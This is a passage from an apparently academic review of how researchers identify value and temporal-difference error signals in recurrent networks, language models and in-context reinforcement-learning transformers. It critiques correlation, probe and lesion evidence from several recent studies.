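A valid test can still be uninformative. Nearly every unit in a recurrent agent receives some trace of past rewards, so nearly every unit has some real relationship with value, and with 10,000 independent episodes a correlation of 0.03 is significant. It is more useful to ask whether the correlation is larger than it would have been without training, and an untrained copy of the network can help to answer this. The copy should receive the exact observations, actions and rewards that the trained network did, because if it selected its own actions, it would select poor ones and have a different history. If 30 of 48 units pass in the trained network and 27 pass in the untrained one, training has probably added little. Hennig and colleagues' comparison of networks before and after training served the same purpose for beliefs.

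Repeating the analysis on networks trained from other random seeds gives independent evidence about what training tends to produce. Units within one network are not independent, because they were trained together and feed into each other. Five networks of 48 units contain 240 units, but the sample size for a claim about training is five.

To separate value from policy, a researcher can choose the history that the network receives. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's copy of the monkey task, the two values were so closely tied that the value of left and the preference for left were almost the same variable. The researcher could instead feed the network eight pulls of each arm in random order, with 2 or 6 wins on the left and, independently, 2 or 6 on the right. A unit that encodes the value of left should respond only to wins on the left. A policy unit should respond to wins on the two sides in opposite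 directions, and a state-value unit should respond to both in the same direction.

A unit that only counts wins on the left would also pass, so the number of pulls should vary too. Three wins in four pulls and six in eight give the same win rate but different counts. Forced histories may put an agent in a state it never encountered in training, for example if it would never have pulled a bad arm eight times by choice. Its next choice should at least be consistent with the forced history.

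Finally, a search through many units will find some by luck. Among 10,000 unrelated features, about 500 will pass a valid test at the 5 per cent level. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, but it doesn't fix a test that ignores drift, so the test has to account for drift before the correction is applied. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the activity of about 40,000 mouse neurons with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. Roughly 70 per cent had a significant correlation, and 35 per cent still did after the correction. Comparing each neuron with prices from other times reduced the figure to 5.6 per cent, and then correcting for the number of neurons reduced it to 0.07 per cent.

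A related error is choosing units and measuring them on the same data, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Among 1,000 units unrelated to value, the best will typically have a correlation with value of about a third over 100 independent episodes, and a plot of its activity will make it appear to track value. Its correlation will be close to zero in 100 new episodes, so units should be measured on different episodes from those used to choose them.

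## Value and prediction-error signals in language models

Drift and correlated variables can also mislead researchers who study language models, which have far more units to search. Two groups have reported units in these models that follow value or TD error, and both lesioned some of them. The lesions show that the units affect the models' performance, but it is much less clear whether any of them carries an error that corrects a later estimate.

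### Brief activity in a model that can look back

In a transformer, brief activity can have lasting effects because of the key-value cache. Suppose a prompt about a game includes the sentence "You get 9 points". A feature active only at the "9" looks transient, but later layers can store its information in their keys and values for that token, and the model can retrieve it hundreds of tokens later.

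Sustained activity is just as ambiguous. If the prompt shows that going left has earned 6, 9 and 9 points, the model can calculate the average of 8 from the text whenever it has to choose. A feature that represents this average would be active at every choice and would look like a stored value, even though the model would be recalculating it each time, without needing to keep an estimate or correct it with a prediction error.

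How long a feature stays active also depends on the sparse autoencoder that defines it. A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that this is why such autoencoders often find only noisy or very local concepts, although the meaning of a text usually changes smoothly. Some features may therefore appear transient because of the autoencoder rather than the language model.

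*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that gives each feature its own memory. Feature $j$ has an activation $a_j$ at each token and a persistent state $h_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

This is the formula of a leaky unit, with a persistence $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each feature. A feature with low persistence depends mostly on the current token, while one with high persistence builds up over many tokens. This separates fast features from slow ones, but the memory is in the autoencoder, so a slow feature is not evidence that the language model itself carries the information from token to token.

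### Three tasks for Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. They gave the model three tasks as text and kept its weights fixed.

The first was a two-step game. Llama chose left or right, which led to a state called "apple" or "orange" but earned no points, then chose left or right again and received points. The outcomes were fixed, so the model only had to find the best route. It played 100 separate games of 30 episodes each, and the researchers picked its actions at random for the first seven episodes so it would see a range of outcomes. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored at about chance.

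Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's choices. Q-learning uses TD errors to estimate the value of each action in each state, including later rewards. The myopic model learns only from immediate reward, and the repetition model predicts that Llama will repeat the actions it has chosen most often. The researchers compared the models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the actual choices. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic model 2,864 and the repetition model 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

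Q-learning and the myopic model differ in how they value the first move. If the best reward after "apple" is 9 points, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 eventually values the move to "apple" at 8.91. The myopic model values it at 0, because the first move never earns points. Q-learning fitted Llama's first choices better, and the overall difference in fit was significant across the 100 games (p = 0.001) but small. Q-learning gave Llama's typical choice a probability only about one and a half percentage points higher than the myopic model did.

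In the second task, Llama read the moves of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid and predicted the next one. The agent lost a point for every move except the one that reached the goal, which earned a point. Llama's predictions improved as it read more, but it could have been memorising the agent's route. To test this, Demircan and colleagues kept the moves the same but replaced every reward with a random +1 or −1. Llama then predicted the moves less accurately, so it must have used the rewards in some way.

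Two further controls make it harder to say how the rewards help. Removing the rewards had no effect early on but made later predictions worse. Swapping their signs mattered less, even though it made the goal look like the one place to avoid. The swapped rewards still gave the goal a different number from every other square, so part of the benefit may have come from marking the goal rather than from treating the rewards as good or bad.

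The third task had no rewards. Llama read 401 words produced by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes, arranged in three tightly connected groups, and predicted each next word. Every node had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25 per cent, and Llama averaged 24.3 per cent. TD methods can learn the successor representation here, which records how often each node is likely to come up, with nearer visits counting for more. The TD error concerns future visits, so it isn't a reward prediction error.

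### Features that follow the TD error

The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each task at each of Llama's 80 layers. They then correlated each feature with the values and TD errors that the Q-learning model calculated. In the two-step game, a feature in layer 34 matched the TD error best, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the moves halfway through a game, much as the calculated error did.

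A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the error share about a third of their variance. It was the highest among all the features in 80 blocks, so it may be partly due to chance. In the grid task, Demircan and colleagues chose four features with correlations of at least 0.75, from four blocks in the second half of the model.

The TD error used in these correlations is smoother than the usual one. Llama has access to its whole history, so the researchers averaged the error over several past moves. In the two-step game they used the last four, partly because this number gave a good match to Llama's internal activity. A single error of 3, surrounded by zeros, then becomes roughly 0.75 for four steps in a row, so a feature can match this signal without being brief.

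In the grid task, the average covered the entire history. Nearly every move costs a point, so an agent whose values start at zero makes errors of about −1 at first, and these shrink as it learns. Their average therefore follows a smooth curve, which could correlate with a feature that tracks prompt length. Demircan and colleagues also compared the features with errors from an agent trained on random rewards, and found weaker correlations in most blocks. But random rewards average about zero and produce no such trend, so this comparison can't rule out drift. The autocorrelation controls developed for neurons would be a better test.

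In both reward tasks, the researchers recorded Llama's activity only at the word just before each move, such as "pick" or "go", and not where the points appeared. A feature that is active at "pick" might carry an error that the model calculated when it read the points, or it might calculate something similar when the choice arrives. These recordings therefore can't show whether the feature becomes briefly active at an outcome, as the textbook error does.

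A reviewer suggested that Llama might look up the episode with the highest reward and copy its moves. Demircan and colleagues tested this with a larger grid and a new starting position in every episode. The look-up model's predictions fell to about chance, because the agent often started somewhere new, but Llama still predicted the moves. The features also correlated more strongly with Q-values than with the look-up model's values. This makes copying unlikely, but other ways of calculating value from the history could produce the same results.

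The graph task produced correlations of 0.62 with the successor representation, 0.60 with its TD error, and only 0.18 with a rival error signal based on how unlikely each step was. The comparison between the two error signals may favour the TD error, however, because the TD error includes a term that marks the current node and the rival signal does not. A feature that merely recognised the current word could therefore correlate with the TD error but not with the rival signal.

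Demircan and colleagues' 2024 preprint covered only Llama, but the conference version adds Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of the correlations reappeared in these models, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model. But both models played the two-step game worse than Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well, even though their features matched the TD error about as closely. A feature can apparently correlate with the TD error in a model that makes little use of it. For these two models, the paper reports behaviour and correlations but no lesion results.

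### Lesions and later value coding

Demircan and colleagues lesioned the feature in block 34 by replacing the block's output before each choice with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with that feature set to zero. Llama scored significantly worse, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation to the TD error did not worsen the fit. This control also used a reconstruction, so reconstruction errors can't explain the worse fit. But a feature with a very low correlation may be weak or rarely active, so zeroing it might do little anyway. A better control would be an equally active feature that is unrelated to the TD error.

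The researchers then multiplied the feature by −10, which the preprint called clamping. Features in later blocks became much less correlated with both Q-values and TD errors. This is the closest either group comes to showing that an error signal affects a later estimate. The evidence is limited because this kind of autoencoder never produces negative feature values, so the later blocks received an input unlike anything in normal use. The intervention may also have changed Llama's choices, and therefore the outcomes it had to learn from.

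The grid task avoids the second problem because the moves were already written. Zeroing the four features made Llama's predictions worse, while control lesions had very small effects. Both zeroing and negative scaling weakened the later coding of Q-values, so the features seem to contribute to Llama's representation of value. However, if the lesion had removed a prediction error, the value of a particular action should have failed to rise or fall after a particular outcome, and weaker correlations don't show that this happened.

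In the graph task, zeroing the block 64 feature that best matched the TD error cut accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent and weakened the coding of the successor representation in later blocks. The correlation with the TD error recovered quickly in later blocks, which might have restored the representation too if only the error had been missing. The feature may have carried other information about the graph, or the error may have recovered too late to help.

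The order of the blocks also limits the feature in block 34 to influencing later blocks, at the same token or at later tokens. Any value estimate it corrects therefore first appears in block 35. That estimate can't affect the feature at the next choice, because the feature depends only on blocks 1 to 34. In ordinary TD learning, each error depends on a value that earlier errors have corrected. The feature can't act as such an error signal over many moves, except through the little information in Llama's own written choices.

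Llama could still perform several updates in successive blocks, as transformers built to run TD learning do. Different features would then have to carry successive errors. It could also calculate values from the whole history at once and produce a signal similar to a TD error in the process. Demircan and colleagues say they have not worked out the circuit behind these features, so both possibilities remain open.

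### Value neurons and how the probe finds them

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models as they worked on mathematics problems and other tasks. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a layer's hidden state. They define value as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current text. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.

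They used TD learning to train a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to estimate this value from one layer's activity. Suppose the probe gives 0.4 at one token and 0.7 at the next, and the answer is then correct. With almost no discounting, both errors are about 0.3, and training adjusts the probe to reduce the squared errors. These TD errors are a real learning signal, but they change only the probe's weights, not the language model's.

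Xu and colleagues ranked units by importance, using the sum of the absolute weights that connect each unit to the probe's hidden layer. They removed the lowest-ranked units and measured how well the probe could still predict, before the model began its answer, whether that answer would be correct. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a question the model will answer correctly gets a higher score than one it will get wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC stayed roughly level when only 1 per cent of the units remained, and they called these remaining units value neurons.

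This shows that 1 per cent of the units is enough, but not that the rest lack the information. If hundreds of units carried copies of it, a probe could ignore most of them and do just as well. Probes trained on a random 1 per cent of units would help to distinguish information concentrated in a few units from information copied across many.

The probe may also rely on simple properties of the question. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons reached an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of an answer, but by then the probe can also use information from the written working. A unit that responds to long questions or untidy working would predict success without being part of a system for estimating reward.

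The value neurons in two models trained further with reinforcement learning overlapped with those in their common base model. At the 1 per cent level, the sets for the base model and each trained model shared about 44 per cent of their members, far more than expected by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore probably didn't create most of these units. But related models may also share coordinates with unusually large activity, which the probe could select for reasons unrelated to value.

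### What happens without the value neurons

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which normally solved 75.2 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the model's accuracy after each lesion. Next-token neurons come from a similar probe trained to predict the next word, and Wanda is a method for finding important parts of a network without using reward.

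| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The effect is large and clearly depends on which units are removed. But an accuracy of 1.2 per cent is hard to explain as the loss of a reward estimate. A model without that estimate might abandon good ideas or leave mistakes uncorrected, yet it should still get many of the easier problems right. This suggests that at least some of these units have a more general function.

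To test whether the lesion in layer 2 specifically damaged reasoning, the researchers compared its effects on reasoning and factual recall. Accuracy fell by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 16.0 on ARC (science questions). It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. The lesion didn't destroy the model's general use of language.

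The comparison does not isolate reward, though, because factual questions also have right answers, which the model has some chance of giving. Units that carry value in general should carry it there too. Factual answers are also much shorter. If a lesion caused a mistake that made the answer wrong at 1 in 500 tokens, 99 per cent of five-token answers would avoid one, but only 37 per cent of 500-token solutions would. The same damage at every token could therefore ruin long solutions while hardly affecting recall. Tasks with long answers but little reasoning, such as copying a passage, would make a fairer comparison.

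Xu and colleagues describe the lesions as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with the few coordinates in language models that have very large activity, which many computations can depend on. The researchers tried removing several known kinds of these coordinates in layer 2, and the largest drop on MATH500 was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. This weakens the second explanation for that layer but doesn't measure the overlap.

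The paper thanks Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, meaning that she fixed the plan in advance. It does not report her findings and says only that the replication improved the researchers' understanding of the lesion results.

### The "dopamine" probe

To measure prediction errors, the researchers divided each answer into paragraphs. They had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph and used the share of correct endings as the value. If 2 of 8 endings were correct before a paragraph and 6 of 8 after it, the value would rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the error would be about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict this error from the model's average activity during the paragraph, then pruned it in the same way. They called the remaining units dopamine neurons.

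With no reward before the end and almost no discounting, the prediction error is nearly the same as the change in value, so the probe can't distinguish a unit that corrects an estimate from one that responds after the estimate has changed. The probe might also work if the model has no internal value estimate, because a paragraph that contains a key result or an obvious mistake often has recognisable wording.

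The researchers trained and scored this probe only on paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. This cut-off makes some sense because small errors are hard to measure. With eight endings at each point and a true value of 0.5 throughout, chance alone would produce an apparent error larger than 0.3 at least about a fifth of the time. But the cut-off also removes the paragraphs where little changed, which is where a prediction error should be close to zero, so the test can't show whether the units stay quiet when things go as expected.

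The cut-off also makes the task closer to sorting good paragraphs from bad ones. If gains and losses are equally common, a probe that separates them perfectly but doesn't measure their size will have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the errors. The actual correlations, averaged over all layers of one model, were much lower: 0.281 with a cut-off of 0.3, 0.152 with 0.1, and 0.193 with 0.4. Some layers had higher correlations, but a typical layer contains only weak information about the error.

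The researchers also normalized each unit's activity by its mean and spread over the whole answer, so the result for an early paragraph depends partly on text the model wrote later. An error signal inside the model can't use that later text, so it would be useful to repeat the analysis using only the earlier text.

The most striking examples come from unit 1,517 in layer 5. Its activity peaked when the model found an important step on the way to an unexpected success, and dipped when the model went wrong on a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The same unit was also selected on another set of mathematics problems. These examples make the prediction-error label plausible, but a few chosen answers can't establish how often the unit peaks without a prediction error or fails to peak when one occurs.

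Xu and colleagues also used the probe to guide a search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four possible continuations and the search program kept the one with the highest probe score. Across three models, this solved an average of 72.3 per cent of MATH500 problems. Choosing continuations at random solved 66.1 per cent, and asking the model how likely each one was to be correct solved 67.3 per cent. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 90.7 per cent with random choices to 94.4 per cent.

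The activity therefore contains useful information about which continuation is better. The size of the gain is less certain, because the MATH500 results used the probe from the best layer, which would exaggerate the benefit if that layer was chosen by its score on the same problems. The search also gives no evidence that the model uses this information, since a separate program read the score and chose the continuation.

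### Improving from rewarded attempts

A language model may be able to improve from reward just by looking back at its better attempts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their earlier answers to a task, each with a numerical reward, and asked them to try again. The answers improved over repeated rounds and got worse when the researchers removed the rewards. They compare this behavioural evidence to a "duck test", which infers what something probably is from how it looks and acts.

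A model can behave this way without computing a prediction error. In one version of the method, every second prompt told the model to base its next answer on the earlier answers with the highest rewards. A model could follow this instruction by attending more to those answers and copying what worked. A researcher could test this by swapping the reward numbers between answers and checking whether the model's attention follows the numbers or the wording.

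### What a lesion can show about a label

A lesion that harms performance shows that the model relied on something in the lesioned units. It shows what those units carry only if it causes a pattern of mistakes that would not be expected if they carried something else. Suppose a model stores an estimate of 6 points for going left and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. A researcher zeroes one quantity for a single update, then checks the new estimate.

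| What the researcher zeroes | Estimate after 6 points | Estimate after 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Prediction error | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reward received | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Stored estimate | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Lesions that lasted for the whole game could not distinguish these three, but a lesion limited to a single update can, because only removing the error has no effect after an expected outcome. Changing the error by a known amount would be an even better test. Adding 10 to it should raise the later estimate for going left by 1 point and leave the estimate for going right unchanged.

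Neither group reports a test like this. Demircan and colleagues show that disturbing the error-like features weakens later value coding, as we would expect if those features helped to update value. However, their lesions covered every choice, and they measured the overall strength of the coding instead of the change after one outcome. Xu and colleagues did not test whether lesioning their dopamine neurons changed value.

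Xu and colleagues also tested the opposite direction by zeroing the top 20 per cent of value neurons in earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. The peaks and dips of unit 1,517 moved, while zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect. An error depends on value, so this lesion should affect a real error unit, but it should also affect any unit that needs the same information about the problem. The researchers showed the result for only this one unit, and the lesion was much larger than the 1 per cent lesions that had already ruined the smaller model's mathematics.

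A single-update test is harder to interpret in a transformer than in a recurrent network because the outcome stays in the text. If a researcher zeroes an error feature at "You get 9 points" and the estimate still rises later from 6 to 6.3, the feature may have been irrelevant, or the model may have retrieved the points from the text when choosing. The researcher can check this by also blocking later tokens from attending to the points. If the estimate then stays at 6, the update depended on the text, but if it still reaches 6.3, other activity must have carried the information forward.

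## Checking the labels in networks whose algorithm is known

Labels based on the time course of activity can be checked in some smaller networks, where researchers know what each part computes. They have written the weights of some of these networks by hand and proved what those weights compute, and have traced the computation of others through their trained weights. Labels on the units of a large language model can't be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance how the model learns from reward.

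Checking a label against a known algorithm is a stronger test than a correlation or most lesions, because the algorithm specifies what each part of the network should hold at each moment. But the networks are small, and their tasks are limited to short chains of states, small mazes or a box-pushing puzzle. One clear failure in such a network shows that a label can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong in larger models.

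### Learning across layers

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, worked out weights that let a transformer estimate the value of a state from a record of past experience. Their transformer uses linear attention, which is easier to analyse than ordinary attention and omits softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

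Each past transition fills one column of the input. The column holds a list of features $\phi_j$ that describe the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward $R_{j+1}$. A final column describes the state whose value the network has to estimate. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi$, and every layer updates $w$ by using all $n$ transitions at once:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma w_l^\top\phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

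The term in brackets is the TD error, and $l$ counts layers, not moments in time. A network with 15 layers therefore makes 15 updates each time it processes the record. In tests on 300 random tasks, its estimates became more accurate as the record got longer, even though its weights stayed fixed.

The errors are easy to locate because only one coordinate of each column changes between layers. That coordinate starts as the reward, and the equations imply that after each layer it equals the transition's TD error under the latest estimate. Suppose a slot machine pays 8 points three times, only the immediate payout counts, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The table compares the transformer's errors with those of a learner that updates after every payout.

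| | First payout | Second payout | Third payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that updates after each payout | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformer, input | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Transformer, after layer 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Transformer, after layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The error shrinks over time in the ordinary learner but across layers in the transformer, where it stays the same from payout to payout at any one layer. A researcher who recorded this coordinate after layer 1 would see steady activity and might well call it a stored value, although it is a prediction error. If the payouts were 6, 9 and 9, the coordinate would be 2, 5 and 5 after layer 1, which correlates perfectly with reward.

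In the final column, which represents the state in question, the same coordinate holds the value estimate with its sign reversed. At past transitions it holds the error, so no single label fits it at every token. The construction also lets early transitions use information from later ones. Most language models don't allow this, so this exact arrangement is unlikely to produce the TD-like features in Llama.

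Wang and colleagues then tested whether training would produce these weights. They trained three-layer transformers, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Training adjusted the weights only to improve the value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the construction, apart from their overall scale. This is much stronger evidence for TD learning than a correlation, because the update can be read directly from the weights.

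In-context TD learning did not appear when the state features or the transition probabilities were the same in every task. Transformers with separate weights for each layer matched the construction less exactly, although their outputs still followed TD learning closely.

Single-layer transformers learned a simpler version that ignores the next state's value. Value estimates start at zero, so in the first update the next state's estimated value is zero and the TD error equals the reward. In a network that makes only this update, an error unit and a reward unit would have identical activity.

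A recurrent network trained in the same way failed, and its estimates got worse with more experience. Wang and colleagues argue that a linear recurrent network can't do TD learning because it only adds up its inputs, while the TD update multiplies each error by the features of a state. The leaky unit that learns without computing an error avoids this problem because it tracks only one value. The failed network had four units in each of its three layers, so the result is weak evidence about larger recurrent networks, or about LSTMs, whose gates multiply.

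### Where the error sits

Two later papers built in-context TD learning differently, and the TD error ended up in different places. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary softmax attention. Each column stores the state's current value in one coordinate and the discounted value of the next state in another. In every layer, each past transition contributes its TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted next-state value minus the current value. Attention then gives more weight to the errors from similar states, and the layer updates the stored values.

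*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) moved from estimating value to improving behaviour. The network has a single block of linear attention. It receives a trajectory and the current parameters of a value estimate, and outputs updated parameters. A separate program uses these to choose actions, collects a new trajectory and feeds it back to the network. In the equations, the attention score between a transition and the parameters exactly equals the TD error.

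| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Liang and Lai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error appears | A coordinate of each past transition | What each transition contributes during attention | An attention score |
| Where the current estimate appears | The final column | Memory coordinates in every column | Parameters in the final column |
| What separates one update from the next | A layer | A layer | A new trajectory |

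All three networks compute a TD error, but only one has a coordinate for it in the vectors that pass between layers. The softmax network has coordinates for the reward and two values instead. A linear probe could still read the error from that network perfectly by adding and subtracting those three numbers. Failing to find an error unit is therefore weak evidence against error-driven learning, and a successful probe is weak evidence that a unit carries the error.

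The evidence that training produces these arrangements is weaker than for the linear value-estimation network. Xie and colleagues prove that their weights minimise a training loss in the limit of very long records and very deep networks, but this doesn't show that training will reach those weights. They also stopped training from overwriting the features and rewards, and they display the learned weights from the point in training when the match was closest. Liang and Lai trained their network to copy the updates of a standard algorithm, so its learning that algorithm is less surprising. They did prove that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough.

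With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee for the softmax network also requires each state to place more than 95 per cent of its attention on earlier visits to the same state. Even then, the guaranteed reduction in the estimate's initial error is less than 5 per cent per layer, or less than 15 per cent over the three layers in the experiments. The actual reduction may be larger.

TD updates can also run across tokens instead of layers. Xie and colleagues mention a concurrent paper in which a transformer makes one update with each token it generates. The errors in that network would also change over time, so a researcher needs to know how a network arranges its updates before deciding whether to look for the errors across layers or over time.

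### A transformer that learns from one reward

A transformer can also learn from reward without TD updates. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained three-layer transformers to find a hidden reward in new environments. The training program supplied the best action for each state, so no reward prediction error adjusted the weights. In each test environment, the network received a record of someone else's exploration, with one memory token per move. It then received a query token for its current state and had to choose an action.

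Some networks learned on a five-by-five grid and others on branching mazes. The test maze had seven levels and 127 states, with the reward at the end of one branch. Every environment used new random numbers to represent its states, so the networks couldn't memorise where anything was.

On the grid, the transformer earned close to the maximum once its record contained a single reward. Fang and Rajan trained two Q-learning agents on the same records until their errors stopped shrinking, but the agents still did worse. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the transformer had been trained on many similar environments and had learned, for example, that a move can be reversed. If the record shows a state only on a path leading away from the reward, Q-learning assigns that state no value, whereas the transformer could work out how to get back to the reward.

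The network also found shortcuts. Given a record of one roundabout route, it took the shortest path in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance. These paths often went through squares that were not in the record.

### The tests for value and planning

Fang and Rajan trained linear probes to read value from the query token. On the grid, the probes worked well for true value but better for a false version based on straight-line distance, although the agent can't move diagonally. A square one step across and one step up from the reward is two moves away, so with a discount factor of 0.8 its value is 0.64, compared with 0.73 in the straight-line version. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network represents the layout of the grid, and that value is readable because it depends on the layout.

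The comparison used the probes' absolute errors, which slightly favours the straight-line version. That version ranges from 1 down to 0.28 across the grid, while true value goes down to 0.17, and a quantity with a smaller range is easier to predict closely. The shortcuts and the later tests of the mechanism are better evidence that the network uses geometry.

In the mazes, the probes could read value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, although routes can be up to 12 steps long. With a discount factor of 0.8, the probes explained at most 53 per cent of the variance. They could have missed a nonlinear code for value, but the network clearly didn't contain the simple gradient that a standard value learner would follow.

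Fang and Rajan next tested whether the agent plans at the moment of choice. If it does, it should retrieve the states between its position and the goal. They estimated each memory token's influence on the chosen action and found that tokens near the current state and the goal had the most. They then stopped the query token from attending to memories of one state at a time, in one layer at a time. Blocking the intermediate states did not make the agent's choices worse.

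These results make step-by-step planning at the query token unlikely. They don't rule out similar computation before that token, because memory tokens also attend to each other as the network reads the record.

### Computations stored in memories

The memory tokens contained more than a record of moves. On the grid, probes could decode both a state's position and the direction of the goal from them. Blocking the query token's attention to memories near its own position or the goal caused errors when done in layer 2, but not in layer 1 or 3. Fang and Rajan suggest that layer 2 compares the two positions to find the direction between them, and that the model then uses this direction to choose an action.

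A memory token can attend only to earlier ones, so memories from before the first reward can't contain the direction of the goal. Yet the network did equally well from states it had encountered only before that reward, so stored directions can't fully explain its performance. It must also be able to compute the direction when it chooses an action.

The maze network used a different method. From almost every state, the best move is back towards the root of the maze. Only the six states on the path from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. Probes could identify the memory tokens on this path, as if each had a tag. They could do this in earlier layers for the moves nearest to the reward and farthest from it than for those in between. Fang and Rajan suggest that the tags spread outwards from the reward as the memory tokens exchange information.

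The network still chose correctly when the query token in the last layer could attend only to memories of its own state, and also when those memories were limited to moves along the path, in either direction. It did worse when they were limited to moves off the path. The memories therefore contain the information needed to choose correctly, but erasing only the tag would better test whether the network uses it.

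The path tag shows how easily a stored result could be mistaken for value. A unit carrying the tag would be active along the whole route to the reward, so its activity would correlate with value. But the tag would be on at the root, which is six steps from the reward and has a value of 0.26, and off at a dead end that is two steps from it and has a value of 0.64. As the network read the record, the unit would also become active briefly whenever the explorer crossed the path, with no prediction error involved.

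Fang and Rajan say this strategy is neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning, and that fits what happens at the query token. In the mazes, however, information seems to spread along the path before the network chooses, which resembles planning done in advance. The full analysis covers the best of several training runs for each task. A six-layer version for the mazes also relied most on memories near the current state and the goal.

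### A plan in recurrent activity

Lasting activity can represent future actions, as it does in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what each move does. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a map with one number for every square of the board.

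The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels. In a "box right" channel, high activity at a square means the network will push a box right when the box reaches that square. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead.

The long-term channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first push there goes right and a later one goes down. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel holds the later push. After the first push, the suppression ends and the short-term "down" channel becomes active. A researcher looking only at the timing could mistake this activity for a response to the first push, although it represents the later push, which hasn't happened yet.

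To form a plan, the network's connections first activate squares near the boxes and the targets, then extend each path by about one square at a time until the two ends meet. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it, so another path can develop. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

### Removing and editing the plan

An ordinary lesion removes both the information a unit has stored and its current computation. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two by erasing only what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network could still recompute part of those channels' activity from its recent input and the other channels.

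| Channels that lost their carried-over activity | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between groups of 37 channels shows that the damage depends on what the channels carry, not just on how many lose it. The other channels evidently hold some useful information too.

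The network is built from LSTM units, but its plan depends more on their hidden state than on their cells. Replacing the hidden state's carried-over content with its average left the network unable to solve any level, while doing the same to the cells reduced performance by 21 per cent. A researcher who looked for memory only in cells with forget gates near 1, like the language model's number units, would therefore have missed where the plan is mainly stored.

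Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the network choose a different move, which tests a channel's meaning as well as its importance. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for an earlier method that used probes. For the agent's moves, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They argue that probes pick up channels that predict the plan without causing it. The results for the agent's moves support this well, but the difference for boxes is only 3.8 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

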